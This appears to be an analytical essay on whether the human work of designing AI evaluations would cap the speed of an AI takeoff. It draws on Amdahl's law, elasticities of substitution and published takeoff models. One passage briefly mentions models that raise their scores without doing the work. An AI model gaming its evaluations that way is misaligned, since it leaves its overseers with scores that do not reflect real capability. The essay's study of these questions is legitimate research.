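# Human evaluation design as a limit on the speed of AI takeoff

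## What an evaluation is and where AI research uses one

In AI research, an evaluation consists of a task, a grader that scores attempts at the task, and a success criterion that defines which score counts as progress. Researchers use evaluations to train models, choose between research ideas, and test finished models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. This raises the question of how fast progress can go if AI does all the coding and runs all the experiments, but people still decide what counts as better.

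The question belongs to the study of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Models of takeoff estimate how long that period lasts. The idea behind them goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". It would also be better than people at deciding what a better machine is, so people would have nothing left to contribute. The harder case comes earlier, when AI does most of the research and people do the rest.

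Recursive self-improvement is the process Good had in mind, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. Writers disagree about how much of the work people can still do before the term stops applying. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses it for full automation, with no human intervention needed. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it far more broadly, including cases where people do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. If a company's staff wrote all the evaluations and its AI did everything else, the process would be recursive self-improvement in Ord's usage but not in AISI's.

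A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that comes from better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of chips held roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues focus on this version because its feedback loop is short: a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They count better training environments among the software advances that could drive such an explosion, which makes evaluations partly a product of the explosion and partly an input to it.

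### Task, grader and success criterion

Suppose a lab has a program that trains a small language model in 60 minutes, and wants it to run faster without changing its output. The task is everything given to the person or AI system attempting the job: the program, a machine to run it on, a time limit and the instruction. The grader could be a script that runs the edited program, times it, and compares the trained model with the original program's. If the new version finishes in 40 minutes, the script returns a score of 1.5. The success criterion might be any score above 1.2, provided the outputs match.

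Most of this is routine engineering. Somebody has to package the program so that it starts the same way every time, give each attempt a clean machine, and repeat the timing often enough to average out noise. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps, can do all of it from a short description.

The phrase "without changing its output" is hard to apply strictly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Many of the best ways to speed up a training program change the order of its additions, and a grader that requires identical digits will reject them. Somebody therefore has to set a tolerance for how much worse the trained model may be, and at what, before the time saved stops being worth it. The right tolerance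 can't be worked out from the code, because it depends on what the lab wants the model for. The lab must also decide whether a speed-up on a small model is evidence of a speed-up on the large ones it cares about. Whoever designs the evaluation also has to anticipate and forbid submissions that load a model saved from an earlier run, since these would finish in seconds and match perfectly.

An evaluation therefore involves two kinds of work, which a common division of AI research assigns to different jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It lists designing benchmarks (fixed sets of evaluations on which researchers compare models) among the tasks of research scientists, along with forming hypotheses and prioritising ideas. It assigns building simulation environments and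 collecting datasets to research engineers. In the speed-up example, the grader requires both kinds of work, because someone has to write the comparison script, which is engineering, and choose what it should compare, which is a judgement about what matters.

A grader can also be a person or another AI model. Researchers call the use of a model as grader "LLM-as-a-judge", and Toner and colleagues describe it as already in use at massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions to problems and support safety training. It lets a lab score a wider range of things without human labour, but someone still has to tell the model what a good answer looks like or trust its grading.

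The example is also easy because the task is well-specified, meaning that its goal and scoring are fixed before work starts. Plenty of useful work is what Toner and colleagues call "messy". The instructions are imprecise, the job depends on a lot of context or on dealing with other people, or success is hard to measure. They find such tasks drastically underrepresented in current evaluations because clean tasks are easier to specify and to score repeatedly. Existing evaluations are therefore a skewed sample of the work people would like AI to do, and the missing tasks are mostly those where the hard part is deciding what counts as success.

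### What a shortage does to each use

Whether a lack of evaluations would slow AI progress depends on what the evaluations are for and on the target supply, which is the rate at which usable new evaluations become available to a research or training process.

**Training.** A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a task setting with an automatic grader, used to train a model by trial and error. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The model learns only from differences between these scores. If each attempt either passes or fails, and the model passes with probability p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99 times in 100. The variance is zero when the model always passes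 (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), so the model learns nothing from tasks it has fully mastered or tasks far beyond its ability.

Training therefore uses up environments, and a model that improves faster uses them up faster. If new ones at the right difficulty stopped arriving, gains from this kind of training would fade even with unlimited chips. A shortage is more likely to be uneven, with plenty of graders in some fields and hardly any in others. Progress would then be faster in the fields with plenty. There is already some evidence of this. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a speed-up in three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct. Companies also deliberately targeted those two fields, so ease of grading may not fully explain the speed-up. Newsroom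 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where RL is harder to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

AI labs use evaluations to choose between ideas. A lab with a thousand possible changes to its training method cannot try them all at full size, so it tries them on small models, scores the results and keeps the changes that score best. AI systems can already run this loop when someone gives them the metric. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists open-ended optimisation of defined metrics among the things that existing evidence shows AI can do.

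A shortage of good evaluations would not slow the experiments themselves, but fewer of them would produce useful information, partly because small task sets can't reliably detect small improvements. If a model passes about half of a set of n tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is the square root of 0.25/n, or 5 percentage points for 100 tasks. The difference between two versions of the model, tested independently, has a standard error of about 7 points, so an idea that raises the pass rate from 50% to 52% can't be distinguished from noise. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.7 points, and the same improvement can be detected. Giving both versions the same tasks helps, but a small set still hides small gains. Research that advances by many small improvements therefore needs a great many tasks, and using AI to generate ideas faster doesn't reduce that number.

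The other part is relevance. A lab that lacks a measure of what it wants will probably use the measure it has, and keep improving that score after the improvements have stopped carrying over to anything else. This looks like progress to the lab at first, but later it needs more and more experiments for each improvement that matters.

**Testing finished models.** When a training run ends, the company needs to know whether the new model is better than the last one, at which tasks, and whether it is safe to release. This kind of testing is needed far less often than the other two uses. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so even a slow supply of new tests might be enough for a while.

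AI evaluations are getting expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. To measure how hard a task is, testers have skilled people do it too, and two of these human baselines per task would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours. The post estimates that this would cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Twenty specialists working full time could finish in four weeks, so at this size money and recruitment are bigger obstacles than time. If each task took a person six months, the baselines would take at least six months no matter how many people were hired. At METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated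 research are also getting harder to measure.

A company that lacks good tests of its finished models can still keep training, either after waiting for better tests or without knowing quite what it has built. Going ahead without them is faster in the short run. But under recursive self-improvement, the finished model also does the research for the next round, so a company that mistakes a worse model for a better one will use the worse one for that research.

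### Other work that goes by the name of judgement

People often say that what AI cannot yet supply in research is "judgement" or "research taste", which some takeoff models include as a variable. Both terms cover several jobs. According to AISI, at the end of November 2026 AI agents wrote and ran code, fixed research infrastructure and carried out experiments, and in some projects AI systems proposed and tested their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

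Setting priorities means choosing topics. In the example above, the lab chooses to spend a month on training speed rather than on something else. Judging results means reading the winning submission, checking that the speed-up is real, and deciding whether to adopt it. Evaluation design comes between these steps. It means turning "make training faster" into a tolerance, a timing procedure and a threshold before any submission exists.

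The distinction matters for speed because the three jobs grow at different rates. Review grows with output. If AI systems produce ten times as many results and a person must read every one, the lab needs ten times as much reading. The work of choosing topics grows with the number of projects. An evaluation is expensive to build but can then score a million attempts for little more than the price of the computing, until the models master it or its score stops reflecting what the lab wants. A good evaluation can also take over much of the reviewing. When researchers have to read each result to judge its quality, they are often doing the job of a grader that nobody has built, so a company's records may show a shortage of reviewers when what it lacks is evaluations.

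Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a precedent for separating these jobs. It breaks the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, using a structure modeled on the database that US economists use to describe occupations. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Epoch split a task whenever it expected AI to automate the parts at very different times, and took extra care over tasks that require taste, because people disagree about those. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective, but its rule for splitting tasks is sensible here, since AI might learn to review results well some years before it can say what a good result would be, or the other way round.

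### Two answers

One answer to the opening question is that the pace at which people make evaluations would cap the pace of everything else. This applies Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the rest takes up most of the time. In a looser version, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", progress may be very rapid but keeps revealing new kinds of work that only people can do. The opposite answer is that AI will take over evaluation design too, and that faster progress will itself remove the obstacle. One company employee at the 2025 workshop was already using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand RL environments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found progress running at about twice its earlier rate, with no sign of a bottleneck. Chan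 and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion, and say there are no data yet on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

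## How one slow input limits the speed of the whole

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors don't speed up the parts of a program that can't be split among them, so those parts limit how fast the whole program can run. Amdahl's law also applies to a research project in which AI speeds up most of the work and people do the rest at their old pace.

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours of human work, with 10 spent designing evaluations and 90 on everything else. AI now makes everything else 100 times faster, which cuts the 90 hours to 0.9. Evaluation design still takes 10 hours, so the project takes 10.9 hours in total and is finished about 9.2 times faster than before.

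In general, let s be the share of human hours that went to evaluation design before AI helped, g the factor by which AI speeds up the other work, and h the factor by which it speeds up evaluation design. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s)/g + s/h, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s)/g + s/h).

As g grows without bound, the first term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches h/s. With s = 10% and h = 1, that limit is 10. A speed-up of 9.2 is already close to it, and making AI another ten times faster at everything except evaluation design would raise the speed-up only to 9.9. If AI instead made evaluation design five times faster, the speed-up would rise from 9.2 to about 34, and the limit would rise to 50.

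The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate. The resulting speed-ups are also for research labour alone, and AI progress depends on compute too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that labour would have to be about five times faster to double the pace of progress.

### Where the freed researchers go

The limit of 10 assumes that time saved on other work goes into evaluation design. Someone who finishes the other work in under an hour goes straight on to the next evaluation, and ends up spending 92% of the working week on evaluation design. This happens automatically for a single researcher, but in a company with specialised staff, people have to move from other jobs into evaluation design.

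Suppose a team of 100 people includes 10 who design evaluations, and AI takes over the work of the other 90 and does it instantly. If those 90 leave or do other work, the ten designers still produce as many evaluations a month as before. If every piece of research needs its own new evaluations, research then goes no faster. It speeds up tenfold only if all 90 move to evaluation design and do it as well as the original ten. If half of them move, or all of them move but work half as well, the speed-up is at most 5.5-fold.

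At Anthropic, some of the freed time has gone to supervision. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. In response, employees monitor the agents and build tools that show what the agents are doing, which the paper calls "meta-work". Some of this may amount to writing graders, but most of it sounds like supervising agents rather than deciding what they should aim at. Hiring managers also now put more weight on judgement and less on implementation, which might give the company more people who could design evaluations.

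Code review is the clearest case of a slow human step so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that human review "has become a new bottleneck" as staff push out more code, and describes this as a signature of Amdahl's law. The company has partly automated review with an AI that now reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. In the formula, this automation raises h for code review.

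Evaluation design fits Amdahl's law less well than review does, because a lab can reuse a good evaluation, at least for a while. How much evaluation design limits the lab's speed depends on how much it can reuse the evaluations it has.

### When other inputs can make up for a shortage

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. More exactly, if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, σ is the percentage by which a sensible buyer raises the ratio of the cheaper input to the other. When σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to AI research. In its analysis, whether one input can hold back the output depends on how complementary the inputs are.

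The usual way to put an elasticity into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [s·E^ρ + (1 − s)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here E is the amount of evaluation work, X is the amount of everything else, and Y is the speed of research, each measured as a multiple of its level before AI. The share s is the same as before. The exponent ρ is related to the elasticity σ by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, so it is negative when σ is below 1.

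If evaluation work stays at its old level (E = 1) while AI supplies unlimited amounts of everything else, the speed of research approaches s^(1/ρ) when ρ is below 0, because X^ρ approaches zero as X grows. For s = 10%, the limit is 10 at ρ = −1 (an elasticity σ of 0.5) and 100,000 at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). Halving the share from 10% to 5% at ρ = −1 only raises the limit from 10 to 20. The elasticity therefore matters much more than the share, although people who argue about bottlenecks mostly argue about the share.

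Amdahl's law and the function with ρ = −1 both give a limit of 10, but on different assumptions. Amdahl's law assumes that other inputs can't substitute for evaluations at all, and that every freed researcher moves to evaluation design. The function with ρ = −1 allows some substitution but assumes that no researchers move. If they do move, evaluation work rises tenfold, and so does the limit, whatever the elasticity. The table shows the limits with and without this move for a 10% share. Its last column shows the speed-up when AI makes other work 100 times faster, evaluation design gets no faster, and researchers divide their time to get the most research done.

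| Elasticity σ | ρ | Limit if evaluation work stays at its old level | Limit if freed researchers move to it | Speed-up at g = 100, with movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 316 | 3,162 | 43 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 52 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | 63 |

The last column varies far less than the limits do. Apart from the strictest case, speeding up other work a hundredfold produces an overall speed-up of between 28 and 63 times. Elasticity determines how far an acceleration can eventually go, but has less effect on its early stages. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the same pattern with compute as the slow input: varying ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until the supply of AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold.

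In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) derives the limit with movement for research in general, where some tasks remain human-only. The limit is the human-only share of tasks raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). For the elasticity σ, Tadepalli uses a baseline of 0.61, borrowed from another model, and a range from 0 to 0.83. If the human-only share were 10%, the limit would be about 370 at the baseline and from 10 to about 760,000 across the range.

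Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between evaluation design and other research. Even for compute and research labour, the estimates in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) range from strict complements to substitutes, depending on the specification. Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy, mostly for labour and physical capital, also vary widely, from −1.2 to −0.15 according to Forethought. If evaluation work has a 10% share and stays at its old level, the maximum speedup in research is 7-fold at one end of that range and 4.6 million-fold at the other.

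Forethought also gives reasons to distrust such numbers. They usually come from data in which the ratio between the two inputs varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Elasticities estimated over longer periods also tend to be higher, and the economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become abundant. An AI lab short of evaluations would have a strong incentive to do the same, for example by finding training methods that get more out of each evaluation, and fast AI researchers might find such methods quickly.

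One can also run the calculation backwards, as Forethought does for compute, by asking which limits on the speed-up are believable and what elasticity they imply. Suppose a lab had unlimited AI labour but could add only as many new evaluations each year as it does today. A limit of 100,000 would mean getting 100,000 years of research out of one year's evaluations, which is very hard to believe because the lab would master or wear out its evaluations long before then. A limit of 1, meaning no speed-up, is also hard to believe. These intuitions deserve little weight, but they suggest an elasticity well above zero and below 0.83.

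### The limit applies to speed, and it can move

A limit on the speed of AI progress does not limit the level AI eventually reaches. If evaluation design held research to ten times its old pace, three years would still produce thirty years' worth of research. Takeoff would take longer than it would without the limit, but it would still be very fast by historical standards.

The limit also rises when evaluation design becomes more productive. In Amdahl's formula, the limit is h/s, where s is the share of research time that evaluation design originally took and h is designers' productivity relative to the start. If better tools doubled that productivity every year, a limit of 10 would become 20 after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. Once everything else is nearly instant, research accelerates only as fast as evaluation design does. If more capable models need harder tests, and each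 new test takes twice as many hours to design, the limit falls from 10 to 5.

AI may also take over parts of evaluation design completely, which reduces the share left to humans rather than making their work faster. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity, cutting the human-only share from 10% to 5% raises the limit on overall speed nearly sixfold.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

The best attempt to infer an elasticity from an AI company's data is a July 2026 note by Thomas Kwa of METR. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa works out what an eightfold increase implies about the elasticity between coding and everything else researchers do.

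Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. Suppose code and other work were strict complements (an elasticity of substitution of zero), so that each piece of other work used a fixed amount of code. If coding then took no time, researchers would spend all their hours on other work and get twice as much of it done. They would have a use for only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase would be impossible.

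Low elasticities above zero are possible, but they imply that researchers would behave oddly. At 0.3, researchers would have little use for extra code and would move most of their time to other work. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding about 114 times faster per hour and researchers spent 3.5% of their time on it. At 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster and take up 17% of their time. Kwa thinks the real speed-up is smaller and the real share of time larger, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

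That conclusion is only as good as the eightfold figure, which Anthropic itself says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa names several ways it could mislead:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI.
- Researchers may be producing code of little value that nobody would have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks.
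- They may also write more code than is useful because writing it has become fun.

Kwa's middle estimate for wordiness, 1.83, cuts the increase from eightfold to about 4.4-fold. With that figure in Kwa's equations, an elasticity of 0.3 implies a coding speed-up of about 20-fold and 11% of time spent coding. This result is much less implausible, so the lower bound of 0.5 is fragile. The case against strict complementarity is stronger, because it fails only if the real increase was twofold or less. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him about how much to infer from a single metric, and one of them, Nate Rush, suggests the increase in real code might be closer to 2.5-fold.

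Even a solid estimate would not isolate evaluation design, because Kwa's "other work" combines thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues, and evaluation design is at most a part of it. The elasticity between code and that whole category could be high even if the elasticity between code and evaluations were close to zero. A lab might use its extra code to plot results and tidy its infrastructure, and still have no more trustworthy measures of progress than before. Graders are also partly code, so some of the eightfold increase may be evaluation work. Kwa's note does offer a method, which is to infer the elasticity from how people change their use of time.

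### The bet against Amdahl's law

The best-known argument over Amdahl's law and takeoff concerns AI 2027, a 2025 scenario with supporting forecasts. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how many times faster AI would make AI research at each of several milestones. The multiplier is 25 once AI can do the job of the best human AI researcher, 250 once AI is vastly better than that researcher, and 2,000 at artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecast's median estimates are that, without help from AI, the first step between these milestones would take 19 years and the second would take 95 years.

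In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), software engineer Steve Newman objects that speed-ups of this size require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. If speed-ups came only from doing the same work faster, a multiplier of 2,000 would leave each researcher room for one hour of unaccelerated human work in a 2,000-hour working year, and a multiplier of 250 would leave room for one eight-hour day. Newman lists designing evaluations among the activities that the forecast's simple picture of research leaves out. He adds that if people find it hard to judge the quality of a model's output on some kind of task, it isn't clear how a lab could quickly improve the model at that task, whatever happens elsewhere.

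AI 2027 addresses a version of this objection. It describes an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in running them, when running them takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2, but progress could more than double if the AI chose much better experiments, because each one would yield more. The same might be true of evaluations if better ideas made each test more informative. Newman accepts that this happens to some extent, but doubts that it can make up for every slow activity when the target is a speed-up of hundreds or thousands of times.

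In the discussion below the post, Newman gives an example with 200 activities. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and no real help with the last ten. If each of those ten makes up at least 0.1% of the workload, together they make up at least 1%, so research can go at most 100 times faster. One reply was that an AI merely as good as people at the last ten, but running 30 times faster, would raise the limit to 3,000 times. Newman answered that speed doesn't help with work an AI does badly. If AIs are poor at choosing experiments, people still have to choose them, however many AIs there are and however fast they run. In the formula, the disagreement is about whether h is 1 or 30. Faster thinking raises the limit if AI-written evaluations are as good as human ones, but neither speed nor more copies help if the evaluations are unusable.

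Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed Newman's mind by objecting that an AI at the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone by definition outperforms people at whichever research task would otherwise be the bottleneck. An AI that couldn't design evaluations would not have reached the milestone. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might raise his estimate of how long the milestones take to reach. On this view, hard evaluation work delays the start of the fastest phase but does not affect its speed.

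Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, expects the phase before full automation to be short. Coding projects that take people months are also vague and offer few intermediate results that a computer could check, so an AI able to do them would already have much of the skill needed for less tidy work. Later events count somewhat against this. By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, but the company still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals. Coding ability has advanced faster than at least some of the skills that evaluation design needs, though we can't tell from this how long those skills will lag.

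### Whether evaluation design is such a step

Elsewhere in the same discussion, a commenter argued that Amdahl's law could also favour AI. For example, one task might take people 100 years while the other 199 take a year each, and AI might be 100 times better at the long one. Newman replied that human research has no single serial task of this kind, and asked the commenter to name one. A serial task is one whose steps have to happen in order, so adding people doesn't shorten it. Anyone who thinks evaluation design will hold back a takeoff faces the same challenge to name such a task.

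Most evaluation design can be done in parallel. Separate teams can write separate tasks, and a company can hire more teams. A lack of evaluations for legal work doesn't stop anyone from writing evaluations for chip design. In this respect, a shortage of evaluation designers looks like an ordinary shortage of skilled labour, which can ease as companies spend more and workers change jobs.

Some evaluation design has to happen in order, because a lab often learns what to test next from the failures of the model it has just built. If designing the next set of evaluations takes two weeks after each new model, there can be at most 26 rounds a year, however many people work on it. Labs can avoid some of this delay by preparing tasks at many levels of difficulty in advance, but it is harder to prepare for a model that finds a new way to raise its score without doing the work. Adding designers also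 requires someone to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats coordination as a separate research input, and effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the capacity to organise it. The elasticity of substitution between the two is therefore zero, so hiring more designers wouldn't help once coordination was the scarcer input.

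Evaluation work is also spread unevenly across fields. Newman expects fields such as law or health care to need their own methods of judging outputs, probably with experts from each. But a software intelligence explosion needs AI to get better mainly at AI research, which Chan and colleagues describe as a primarily digital field with many clear measures of success. Evaluation design could therefore delay progress in medicine or law for years and still have much less effect on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Within that loop, the evaluation work most likely to stay slow is choosing measures for research whose value takes a long time to show.

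A company might be able to use Kwa's method to find out how much slow evaluation design holds back its research. Suppose evaluation design took 10% of researchers' time before AI, and AI has since made everything else 100 times faster but evaluation design no faster. If researchers divide their time sensibly, evaluation design should now take 92% of it if the elasticity is 0, 53% if it is 0.5, and still 10% if it is 1. Anthropic may already have the records needed for this test. According to Tadepalli, it has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it, but has published only aggregate shares. According to a company figure cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figure doesn't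 show how much of that 26%, or of the other 74%, was evaluation design.

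## Where evaluation work sits in published takeoff models

Economists and forecasters built the published takeoff models without company records of this kind. The models have a few broad inputs, usually research labour and compute, and none of those discussed below has evaluation design as a separate input. Evaluation design is therefore either part of a broader input, and grows as fast as that input does, or is left out, which in effect assumes that evaluations require no resources.

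### Evaluation design as research labour

Tom Davidson published an early and influential takeoff model, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, in 2023. Its inputs are spending on chips, hardware research and software research, which together raise effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). As effective compute grows, AI takes over more cognitive tasks, including tasks in AI research. Davidson's median estimate was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Evaluation design would be one of the research tasks, and if AI took it over late, it would slow the rest of the research until then. The model could therefore represent a slow task of this kind, but Davidson didn't identify one.

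Forethought's later work starts at the point where no such task is left. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Thomas Houlden, begins with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed, and three equations describe what happens next (leaving out some constants):

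Ṡ = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

R = L^α·C^(1−α)

L = d·S

S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β is larger when good ideas run out faster. The last equation creates a feedback loop, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

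Combined, the equations make the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). Progress accelerates if λα is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns parameter r = λα/β is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1.2 and, for illustration, λα is 0.3. Software has recently doubled about every three months, and Forethought's median guess is that full automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, until software approaches its limits and r falls.

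Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, from software and compute combined. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

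These results assume that people cause no further delays, for example by stopping to understand new developments or check that they are safe. Forethought doesn't mention evaluation design among these delays, and doesn't need to, because an AI that can replace every researcher can also replace the ones who write evaluations. The supply of evaluations therefore grows along with L and never runs short. The model covers what happens after AI has taken over evaluation design, so it doesn't show whether evaluation design will delay that point.

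RL environments also belong in S, because Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts training methods and better training data as software. The later paper doesn't separate progress due to new data from progress due to new algorithms, though Forethought discussed data bottlenecks in a 2026 essay.

### What the estimates of r measure

The evidence for r comes from research where the evaluation already existed. To estimate r, researchers compare the growth in research effort with the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Forethought's earlier paper collects several measurements of that fall. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation, every four months for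 Go, and about every eight months for language models.

Scoring takes little work in all of these cases. People labelled the images once, a game of Go has a winner, and a language model in training predicts words that are already in the text. The same is true of Tadepalli's other estimates: 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Such data could not have revealed a shortage of evaluations. The estimates measure how quickly extra research leads to improvement once somebody has settled what counts as better, so r may be lower for research that keeps needing new evaluations.

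The estimate of r could also be too low. Forethought points out that fixed tests miss improvements that let AI do new things, and that these may have mattered more than efficiency gains. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations. Nobody has a good way to measure how much progress that was. The improvements that fixed tests miss often had no evaluation beforehand, so the data leave out some of the gains from this kind of research as well as some of the resources it uses.

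### The debate about compute

Forethought's equation for R multiplies labour and compute together, which amounts to an elasticity of substitution of 1. Enough labour can then make up for any shortage of compute. Epoch AI objected that the two inputs are probably complements, and cited an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4 in the constant-elasticity function. Forethought replied in its note on compute bottlenecks. If labour and compute have equal weight, ρ = −0.4 means that unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. At ρ = −0.2 the limit is about 32 times, and at ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024 times. (The limits for evaluation work in the previous section were much higher for the same ρ because they gave the slow input a 10% share instead of half.)

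Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, so it settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Its author gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

If evaluations were the scarce input, some of Forethought's arguments would still hold. First, estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Eight AI researchers surveyed for another project guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. Smarter AI might improve evaluations in the same way, if it is good at making them. Second, AI can improve by several routes, and a lab will use whichever needs least of the scarce input. This seems true of evaluations too, since a lab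 with no good measure of legal reasoning can still work on making its models cheaper to run, where the measure is obvious.

The argument that compute isn't really fixed does not carry over to evaluation tasks. Forethought says the number of experiments is what matters. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments grows during a software intelligence explosion even without more chips. Better algorithms do not increase the number of good tasks in the same way. If anything, they reduce it, because a more capable model masters some of the tasks the lab already has.

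Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on staff, wages, compute use and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in all. If firms buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are easy to substitute. By this measure, the elasticity is 2.58. But a research experiment may have to be close in size to the largest models to be informative, and those models have grown greatly. When Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity is −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

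The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, firms spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Judged by the price of compute, they seem to have bought more because it got cheaper, but judged by the price of an experiment, they seem to have spent more because they couldn't do without experiments. The data aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

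If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only high enough returns to research. Below 1, it requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a human research team of constant size would already have been enough to cause one.

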